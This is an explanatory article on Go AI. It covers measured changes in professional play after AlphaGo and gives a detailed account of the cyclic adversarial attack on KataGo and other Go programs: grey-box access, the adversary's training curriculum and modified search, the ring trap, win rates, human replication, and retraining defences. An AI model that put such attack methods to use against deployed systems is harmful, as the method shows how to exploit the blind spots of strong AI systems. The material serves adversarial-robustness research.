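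Deeper search can show that a move is bad if its refutation is only a few moves away. For a move like the shoulder hit, extra visits mostly replace estimates of one set of middle-game positions with estimates of slightly later ones. It is some evidence for a move if it remains the top choice as the number of visits increases, but results from solvers show that an evaluation can stay constant for a long time and still be wrong.

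Success in human games is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Kim Jiseok's win is one game by a very strong player, and most of the game had nothing to do with the opening. Wu thinks small opening advantages matter in games between top programs but much less between humans, whose later mistakes are larger. The popularity of an opening isn't independent evidence, since many players adopted it because programs recommended it.

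The moves that programs prefer have also changed over time. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are the clearest documented case because they changed within one training run, and the last change came after the program was already superhuman. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, modern programs also rate some of the 2016 AlphaGo's extensions (stones played along the side to give a friendly stone more room) as inefficient. A player who copied those extensions because AlphaGo had beaten Lee would have learned moves that stronger programs now reject.

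A win by a superhuman program is a good reason to investigate an unfamiliar move. It shows at least that the move didn't lose against the replies that opponent actually played. The evidence for the move is much stronger when later programs with different training still choose it. By this standard, the early 3-3 invasion and move 37 are both well supported as good moves, but not as uniquely best ones.

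Some new moves may also be neutral. In Fan's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a self-play game, the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang call one early exchange unusual but say it loses nothing. The program wins just as often with a neutral move as without it, so the move's presence in won games is not evidence that it helps.

### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

Professionals have studied with these programs for about a decade, and researchers have measured how the professionals' play changed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.86 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that humans learn most from programs at this stage.

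For each move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move, in percentage points, is then

$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human move})$$

If KataGo's choice would give the player an estimated 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the move scores 97. After adjusting for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

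They measured novelty without using a program, by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the collection. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game. These moves naturally come later as the collection grows, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier. More than half of the novel moves occurred before move 10, and 99% of the games had left known sequences by move 21.

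A regression then compared the quality of each game's novel move with that of the other moves, adjusting for the player and the move number. The coefficients imply these differences in quality, in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves before the arrival of superhuman programs:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

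Novel moves improved by 1.11 percentage points and other moves by 0.60. Novel moves used to be noticeably worse than other moves and are now almost as good. Each player makes 30 of these 60 moves, so if gains of 0.60 points per move add up, they come to about 18 percentage points per player by move 60, compared with a player of the old standard.

The paper's title attributes the improvement to increased novelty, but the table supports this only weakly. Each game has one novel move by this definition, or about one in 60 of the moves studied. The extra gain on those moves therefore accounts for only about 1% of the average improvement. A novel move could also lead to better play afterwards, which this calculation doesn't include. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

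The researchers also tested whether professionals had merely memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also improved for moves 21 to 50, where almost every position is new, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Novelty still increased when the researchers added 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the collection and dated them just before superhuman programs appeared. This is good evidence that professionals learned something more general than a list of moves.

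### KataGo as the measure of human quality

All these quality scores come from KataGo. The results show that professionals now choose moves KataGo rates more highly, which means they play better only if KataGo's estimates are right. If programs overrate an opening and professionals learn it from them, the study would record an improvement. Removing the moves that match KataGo's first choice doesn't fix this, because KataGo also scores the remaining moves.

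*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) defends this kind of measure, arguing that a program no better than the players couldn't detect their improvement, while a superhuman program provides an objective standard. KataGo's scores are objective in that they apply the same standard to a game from 1950 and one from 2021, but they are still estimates, and nobody can check them against the game value of an opening position.

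Professionals' results against each other can't show whether they have all improved, because one side's win is the other's loss and their combined win rate stays at 50%. Measuring improvement requires an outside standard, and KataGo is probably a good one on average, because it is much stronger than the players it scores. A few overrated openings can't easily explain a very large and general rise in quality. But the study isn't independent evidence that any particular new move is good, because it assumes the evaluations that are in question.

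### More complicated games

Cerioli and colleagues studied a different change. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other, which they call strategic tension. KataGo first predicts who will own each point at the end. The researchers then identify the groups of stones and the contested empty areas, and place a stone at random on an empty point to see which predictions change together. The link between two groups or areas i and j has the strength

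$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

- d_ij is the distance between i and j, and L_0 sets how quickly links weaken with distance. It shrinks as the board fills up.
- Δ_i is the change in the predicted ownership around group i, or in area i, after the random stone. The bar means an average over several such stones.
- E_i and E_j are weights. In a link between two groups, a group with fewer liberties gets more weight. In a link between a group and an area, a group with more liberties and a larger area get more weight.

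The position's tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It is high when one move could affect many groups and areas at once. To compare periods, the researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026.

Tension was roughly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The tension in professional games after 2016 comes close to that in Leela Zero's games. But compared with earlier professionals, these players move slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the programs in computer tournaments do the opposite, so the professionals aren't simply copying where programs play.

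Tension falls as human players get stronger. Beginners' games have extremely high tension because they are full of unresolved local fights, and random moves produce more tension than professional play. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that learning from AI, not general improvement, explains the rise in tension among professionals.

The timing makes this only partly convincing. They link the rise from 2008 to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But Regan notes that Go programs stayed far below professional level for years after they began using that method, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably started the trend, even if AlphaGo and its successors strengthened it.

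The title also claims that humans have learned to handle complexity. But in balanced positions, human error rates still rise steadily through the late middle game, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low. The researchers say that players have learned to enter more complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

Unlike the study of move quality, this study uses KataGo's predicted ownership to measure how connected the position is. The result is almost unrelated to KataGo's estimate of who is winning, so an overrated opening would not automatically raise the tension. A constant error in the ownership predictions would also do little harm, because it would affect every period equally.

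The comparison could still be misleading if KataGo's predictions are less reliable for older games, whose positions differ more from those in its training. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's ownership predictions with Leela Zero's on 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. All 50 positions came from AlphaGo's games against professionals, so the check doesn't cover the older human games in the historical comparison.

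## The cyclic attack on KataGo

The pass-alive defence stopped the passing attack, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program. It learned to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones and then to capture the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues presented these results at a machine learning conference in July 2023. They tested KataGo's strongest network of 2022, and later networks have also trained on positions like those in the attack.

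The choice of scoring rules hardly matters in this attack. According to *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, the adversary captures a large group in the ordinary way, and the games usually continue until every point is settled. Human players counting the final board would find the same winner.

### What the attacker could do

During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, but it could also submit any position to the victim's network and read the output. It had no access to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much. Like a downloaded program, the victim did not learn from its losses.

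The researchers wanted an opponent that beat KataGo without being good at Go, so they judged the attack by its win rate and by how much computation it took. Someone with enough computers could train a stronger program than KataGo, and that program's wins would reveal no particular flaw in KataGo.

The win rate also gives a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, which is how much worse than the game value a strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. If two perfect players alternate colours, each wins half the games, because the same colour wins every time. Let W(σ) be the win rate of an opponent σ that alternates colours against KataGo. Then

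$$\text{exploitability} = \max_\sigma W(\sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\geq\; W(\text{adversary}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody can compute the highest win rate an opponent could achieve against KataGo, but any opponent's win rate gives a lower bound. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. If it played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

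### How the adversary learned

KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the adversary played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on the positions where it was to move. Also training on KataGo's turns would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and used about one forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position. It started from random weights because the researchers' own rules did not allow them to copy KataGo's, and because they thought a random start would steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of playing well. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so at first it learns very little from the win-or-loss label. It can still learn from lost games through KataGo's ownership and score targets.

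At the opponent's turns, the adversary's tree search samples moves according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network, whereas an ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would. At its own turns, the adversary's search follows the usual PUCT rule.

This change lets the adversary plan traps that a competent opponent would avoid. Suppose White makes a threat that wins unless Black answers at one point, and KataGo's policy network gives that answer a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would soon send most of its visits to the saving answer, because that move has the best average value for Black, and the threat would look harmless. The adversary's search sends only about 2% of its visits there, so it estimates that the threat wins about 98% of the time.

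The search also leaves some estimates out of its averages. The value of a move c is

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where the sum covers the positions x that the search has reached after move c, and V̂(x) is the estimate for each. The weight w(x) is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 if KataGo is to move. The adversary's network never trained on KataGo's turns, so its estimates there would probably be poor.

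The policy network predicts KataGo's moves correctly only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns. It predicts the moves much better, but every step takes as much computation as a full KataGo move, so they used the policy-network version for training and most tests.

Training had 28 stages of increasing difficulty. The adversary began against an early KataGo network that used no search. Whenever its win rate passed 50%, it moved to a later network, until it reached the strongest one. The researchers then raised the victim's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, mostly by doubling it, and required a win rate of 75% before each increase. Every victim had the pass-alive defence.

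The whole training process took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. Each game took a lot of computation because the later victims searched deeply. Earlier in training, with 4.7% of KataGo's computation, the adversary already won 64.6% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. With 7.6%, it won 94%.

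### What the trap looks like

A cyclic group is a connected group that loops round and joins itself, enclosing other stones. This made-up diagram shows part of a board, with the victim as Black (X) and the adversary as White (O):

```
      D E F G H J K L M
  13  . O O O O O O O .
  12  O X X X X X X X O
  11  O X O O O O O X O
  10  O X O . O . O X O
   9  O X O O O O O X O
   8  O X X X X X X X O
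   7  . O O O a O O O .
```

Black's ring of 20 stones has one liberty left, at the point marked a. If White plays there, all 20 stones come off the board. Black can't save the ring by capturing the White group inside it, because that group has two eyes.

The trap works if White's inner group keeps a liberty for longer than Black's ring does, even if the inner group doesn't have two eyes. While the ring is safe, an inner group without eyes is dead, because Black has time to capture it. Once White has surrounded the ring from outside, the two groups are in a capturing race, which the inner group may win.

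### One game, move by move

The *Game analysis* page of the project's website has Pelrine's commentary on a typical game. KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move. White was a version of the adversary from shortly before the end of its training.

White's opening was poor. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a strong human would also have had a large advantage from there. White mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black came to dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the attack, because KataGo tends to leave White's moves unanswered where it is already strong.

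At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, as the adversary does in game after game. The four stones were dead by ordinary standards, and Black gradually surrounded them.

White started to use them at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it placed stones around the outside of Black's surrounding group in the top left, until that group was an isolated ring with White stones both inside and outside.

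KataGo had plenty of time to respond. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a player describes how the program plays elsewhere at this stage, often with the small, slack moves that AlphaGo used when it was far ahead. It sometimes makes attacks that its opponent must answer, but the opponent can ignore many of its moves.

KataGo had no reply ready when it left the group alone, although human opponents would normally assume that it had one. In its report on Shin Jin-seo's match, 羊城晚报 observes that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready.

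KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 189. Several simple moves would still have saved it and won the game by a huge margin, and Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, after which the ring could no longer escape. White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

### KataGo's estimate during the attack

KataGo's value network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

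Wang and colleagues measured this with a standard penalty for predictions, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. The penalty is 0.69 for a 50% prediction, whichever side wins, and 4.6 for a 99% prediction that turns out wrong. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty was well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

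In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* follows one in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. A ko fight was going on around the threatened group:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. KataGo had given near-certain estimates for opposite winners two moves apart. Some swings are natural in a ko fight, because a single threat can change who is winning, but the adversary's own estimates for the same moves changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

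### How the strategy emerged

The adversary did not use the cyclic attack at first. Wang and colleagues sampled its games at regular intervals over its 545 million steps of training, and a Go expert on the team looked for patterns in them.

In the early games, the adversary did well only against the weakest KataGo network. Its captures were short and followed no strategy the expert could recognise. These captures suggest that early KataGo networks often misjudge liberties when they play without search.

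After about 220 million steps, a consistent plan appeared. The adversary let KataGo build one huge group with few liberties, then surrounded it with kos and with single stones in atari. KataGo often made the losing move by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected. The adversary then captured the whole group. This worked against strong networks without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the capture came too soon after the mistake for the search to miss it.

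Oddly, the adversary's results against the weakest network got worse in the same period. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large group. It was probably no better at detecting the danger than the stronger networks were.

The adversary began to rely mainly on rings after about 270 million training steps. They still failed against a searching victim until nearly 500 million steps, when the adversary began to build traps that took more moves to complete.

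In the LessWrong discussion *even superhuman go ais have surprising failure modes*, Gleave recalls that the team doubted whether the method could beat the patched KataGo and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some of their processors were idle, and the win rate jumped a few days later.

The strategy also requires a large enough board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but in tests against KataGo with 8,192 visits, it built rings and won games only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

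### Win rates

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The defence has a weakness of its own in seki, which the adversary could have been exploiting. The games without the defence rule this out. The researchers also checked that the adversary was not winning through early passes.

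With fifty games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 57% to 84%, so the drop between 1 million and 10 million visits could be chance. The drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance, so search clearly helps KataGo, but the benefit grows slowly relative to the added computation. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer, and KataGo still lost most of its games to an opponent that used less than a ten-thousandth as many visits.

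Against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. With more visits than that, its win rate stayed level or fell slightly. Its wins apparently come from a learned plan that looking further ahead does little to improve.

In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points, and its losses were by 127.5 to 282.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so the result depends on whether the capture succeeds.

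### How the adversary loses

The researchers examined ten games that the adversary lost to the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. In every one, KataGo formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing.

In six of the ten, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. Most of these moves were also what a player far ahead would choose to finish the game safely, so they don't necessarily show that the program had recognised the danger.

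In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or a move later, but did not. Its search predicted that KataGo would ignore the threat, as the bare policy network would have done, so it did not prioritise the capture. But KataGo's search found the defence and saved the group.

The adversary would lose fewer games if it predicted KataGo's moves better. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary the version of its search that also simulates KataGo's search. It then found the right move in all five positions, although the simulated search needed between 10 and 100,000 visits, depending on the position. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

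### What deeper search repairs

Win rates alone don't show whether search improves KataGo's judgment of rings. The adversary's traps may fail because it predicts a searching opponent less accurately. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

To test the judgment directly, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more time on the same positions. They repeated the test on six other positions, where the mistake came only three moves before the capture:

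| Visits | Winning move found, ten lost games | Winning move found, six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in one of the two remaining positions of the first group and a move that only postponed the decision in the other. It needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to avoid the last of the short traps, which is a large number for a trap three moves deep.

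These games came from the earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished version had faced victims that searched much deeper, and it set longer traps. In 25 of the earlier version's wins, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In 25 of the finished version's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, and every trap was at least five moves long. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), though the samples are small and the expert had to judge by hand when each last chance occurred.

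The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to avoid losing each game. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other.

All five positions come from games that KataGo had already lost at a million visits, so they are harder than average. Even so, the result shows that a shared error can persist despite extensive search.

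### Other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000, as many as in its 20 wins against professionals. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly failed to predict what these opponents played.

The adversary beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). These wins are too few to show which program is more vulnerable, but they are remarkable for such a weak opponent, because the best professionals almost never beat these programs on even terms. *Transfer* lists two of the wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, the adversary must have owned all 361 points at the end of both games.

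An experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion attributes the low rates to differences in move choice, rather than to the other programs judging rings much better than KataGo. According to this commenter, the programs all grossly misjudge the final positions in the same way, but they choose differently among moves that look equally good. The adversary has learned which moves KataGo chooses, and it leaves open many moves that would spoil the trap as long as KataGo would not play them. Leela Zero may play one of these by accident, without detecting the trap.

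The commenter also noticed that the adversary often makes mistakes after reaching a winning position. KataGo rarely punishes these mistakes, so the adversary's training never removed them. Another program may happen to play the right reply.

Results against older KataGo networks fit this account. The finished adversary beat a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did poorly against the much weaker network it had started with.

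### A human plays the attack

The strongest evidence that the weakness extends beyond one network comes from human play. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without computer help. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2023), quoting the Financial Times, places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. A player at that level would normally have no chance against these programs.

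*Human games* reports that Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. In the 100,000-visit game, KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament.

Pelrine also played 15 games against JBXKata005, a modified KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine won 14 games. In the other, the attack captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

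Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A top professional given nine stones would beat any opponent practically every time. In Shin's match, by contrast, KataGo gave the handicap.

Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method as follows. The attacker first builds a small group and gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the program's stones in turn, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. The attacker must also keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Four of Pelrine's wins took about the same course:

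| Opponent | Inner group in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141. JBXKata005 could easily have made its group live or captured important White stones, but it did neither for the rest of the game.

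Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The commenter on LessWrong finds that people play the attack more soundly than the adversary does. Once they are winning, they close off every escape, even ones the program would probably overlook. Most are less reliable than the adversary at setting the trap, because they have practised less.

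The human wins are evidence that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that no ordinary player would find. The adversary queries KataGo's network before every move, so it might have been exploiting such a sequence. Pelrine had no access to the network during play, but he used a general plan and beat programs with different weights.

### The adversary against people

The adversary is a weak player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black.

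The team also ran the adversary on KGS for a month under the name Adversary0, where anyone could challenge it. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, followed by the dan ranks for strong amateurs, so 17 kyu is the level of someone still learning the basics. There it used the cyclic attack against other programs and lost to human novices.

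These games may understate the adversary's strength somewhat, because its search predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the results much, since the adversary depends so heavily on the habits of the network it trained against, but they didn't test this. The adversary also played poor openings against KataGo, whose moves it could predict well, which suggests that it knows little about Go beyond the trap.

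## Why networks misjudge circular groups, and what retraining has changed

Programs with separately trained networks misjudge circular groups in the same way, so the cause is probably something they share. David Wu, KataGo's developer, traces the error to the way these networks combine information from different parts of the board. Other researchers then built a program with a different kind of network, but it lost to the same attack, so they suspect self-play training instead.

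KataGo has trained on cyclic positions since December 2022. Its newer networks beat the original adversary easily, but researchers have repeatedly trained new adversaries that win a large share of games against these networks.

### A way of counting that fails on a ring

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo also shares some board-wide summaries between points, but these are too coarse to show which stones are connected.

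To judge a long group, the network has to combine liberties that may be far apart. Wu suggests that it learns to pass running totals along the stones. If a total of three liberties arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, a total of four continues to the west. As a formula, such a rule might look like this:

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i),\, k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

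Here m_{i→j} is the total passed from stone i to the neighbouring stone j, ℓ_i is the number of liberties at stone i, and N(i) is the set of friendly stones next to stone i. The estimate for the whole group at each stone is its own liberties plus all incoming totals.

If the group branches but never joins itself, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one route, and the count is right. In a ring, the totals keep going round and include the same liberties again. After T layers in a ring of n stones, the rule has counted each liberty about 2T/n times. A ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties would appear to have about 20 liberties after 40 layers. A program that counted this way would predict wins in capturing races that it was losing.

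A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. Wu argues that self-play does little to train the network to use such a method. Large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, and a notable case comes up in professional play only every few years. The small rings around ordinary eyes cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover them and they appear in almost every game.

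Wu was more than 70% confident in this account as a broad explanation, though not in its details. One objection was that KataGo handles many other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside, so miscounting could not fully explain the errors. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because the errors appear consistently with a large ring and disappear without one.

The real error is probably subtler than the one in the formula. KataGo receives some information about liberties as part of its input, so the network doesn't have to count them all. The network also has to estimate whether a group can gain liberties or make eyes, and could make a similar mistake there. Nobody has yet found the suspected counting method inside a network.

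### Positions that differ by one stone

The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues took a position from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, in which KataGo's ring was already lost, and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's status or liberties, or the best next moves. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. The same happened with a simple position the researchers built by hand.

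Wu ran a similar check by cutting the surrounding group while keeping the inner group enclosed, and KataGo's misjudgment disappeared. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. KataGo therefore has trouble with surrounding groups that connect back to themselves, not with surrounded groups in general.

Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the processing of the two boards in a pair starts to differ. Each layer of KataGo's network produces a set of channels, which are grids with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers compared these activations across nine versions of the network, two of which had already trained on cyclic positions.

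The retrained networks were almost the same as the older ones up to about layer 11. Clear differences appeared from about layer 16, especially at layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, which has 256 channels, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The researchers label the two clearest M4 and K15.

The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the network fixed and compared a board that had a closed ring with an altered version of the same board. They also stood out, but less, in a third pair where the ring was alive and KataGo was winning. The researchers think the difference was smaller there because the group was safe regardless of the network's error.

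A few channels respond strongly to the closing of a ring, and retraining changes them, but this doesn't show that they cause the misjudgment. When a network evaluates two boards very differently, some of its later channels have to differ too. M4 and K15 might only reflect which player is ahead. Their sign depends on whose turn it is, which would fit this explanation, since KataGo evaluates a position from the point of view of the player to move. A test could set these channels to their open-ring values and check whether the network then judges the closed ring correctly.

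### A program without a convolutional network

Wu's theory depends partly on information travelling only one step per layer. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, a network in which any two parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. They otherwise trained it much like KataGo, entirely on self-play games.

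Their strongest transformer had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same computing time per move, but the researchers estimate that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, it ranked among the top players on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan, winning one by 4 points.

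Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at the same number of visits. The program misjudged cyclic positions even on an 11×11 board, where a ring has to be fairly small.

In a typical game, the retrained adversary had built its inner group in the centre by move 49, but the transformer did not complete the ring around it until move 248. The transformer then captured the inner group at move 255, which should have made the ring safe. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

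The result rules out the idea that only convolutional networks have this weakness. It is less damaging to the rest of Wu's theory, which also relies on large rings being too rare in self-play for the network to learn them. Before the experiment, Wu had said that a transformer could do better or worse. A transformer has direct access to the whole board, but it still has to learn to use it, and it may learn a simple rule that works in nearly all its training games.

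The comparison with KataGo is also uneven, because training the transformer took less than 3% of the computation used to train KataGo's 2022 network. Training the adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, although most of this went into its earlier training against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would solve the problem.

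Some evidence suggests that a network's design affects how often the program fails. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In tests based on 24 games with circular patterns, the original adversary's attack succeeded against it 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% against the network without transformer layers. But KataGo's retrained networks also resisted the original adversary and then lost to new ones, so this test doesn't show how well the mixed design would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

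### The case for blaming self-play

Because the convolutional design is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn to judge groups in a way that works in those games but fails badly elsewhere.

Another weakness of their transformer supports this suspicion. Ryan Li won the first game after steering it into the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that earlier programs also misplayed. KataGo had learned to handle the opening from positions that people added to its training, which the transformer did not receive. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game and lost. Two very different types of network therefore had the same two weaknesses after self-play.

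After KataGo began training on cyclic positions, its judgment of many of them changed dramatically within two months, according to Wu, although they appeared in only a small share of the training games. This suggests that the network could learn to judge at least some circular groups and had lacked examples before.

However, the case against self-play is mostly an argument by elimination. Nobody has trained two otherwise similar Go programs, one by self-play and one by another method, and then attacked both. The other method could, for example, maintain a varied population of opponents, some rewarded for finding weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may instead be deep learning in general.

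ResTNet is a partial counterexample. Tseng and colleagues report that it learned from recorded games of humans and convolutional programs rather than from self-play, yet the attack still worked about a quarter of the time. But if those games contained few rings, or the programs had misplayed them, ResTNet would have had the same gap.

Later retraining added many rings, which helped the networks with the kinds they trained on but not enough with others. This is a more serious difficulty for the explanation that self-play contains too few rings, because if that were the only problem, adding more should have fixed it. The shortage may explain why the weakness appeared, but it seems to persist because the networks generalise little from one kind of ring to another.

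### Starting training games from cyclic positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's main training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The scores of these games provide training labels for positions that normal self-play rarely reaches. Online players later found other kinds of ring, and the share of such games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

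This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues report that it won none of 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 32 visits, and only 119 of 2,050 at 11 visits.

They then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

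Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, and again against a stronger one from May 2024. Before the second of these attacks, Wu had added positions from the first to KataGo's training. The results were as follows:

| KataGo network | Time training on cyclic positions | Newest adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate with more visits | Adversary's training compared with KataGo's |
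|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

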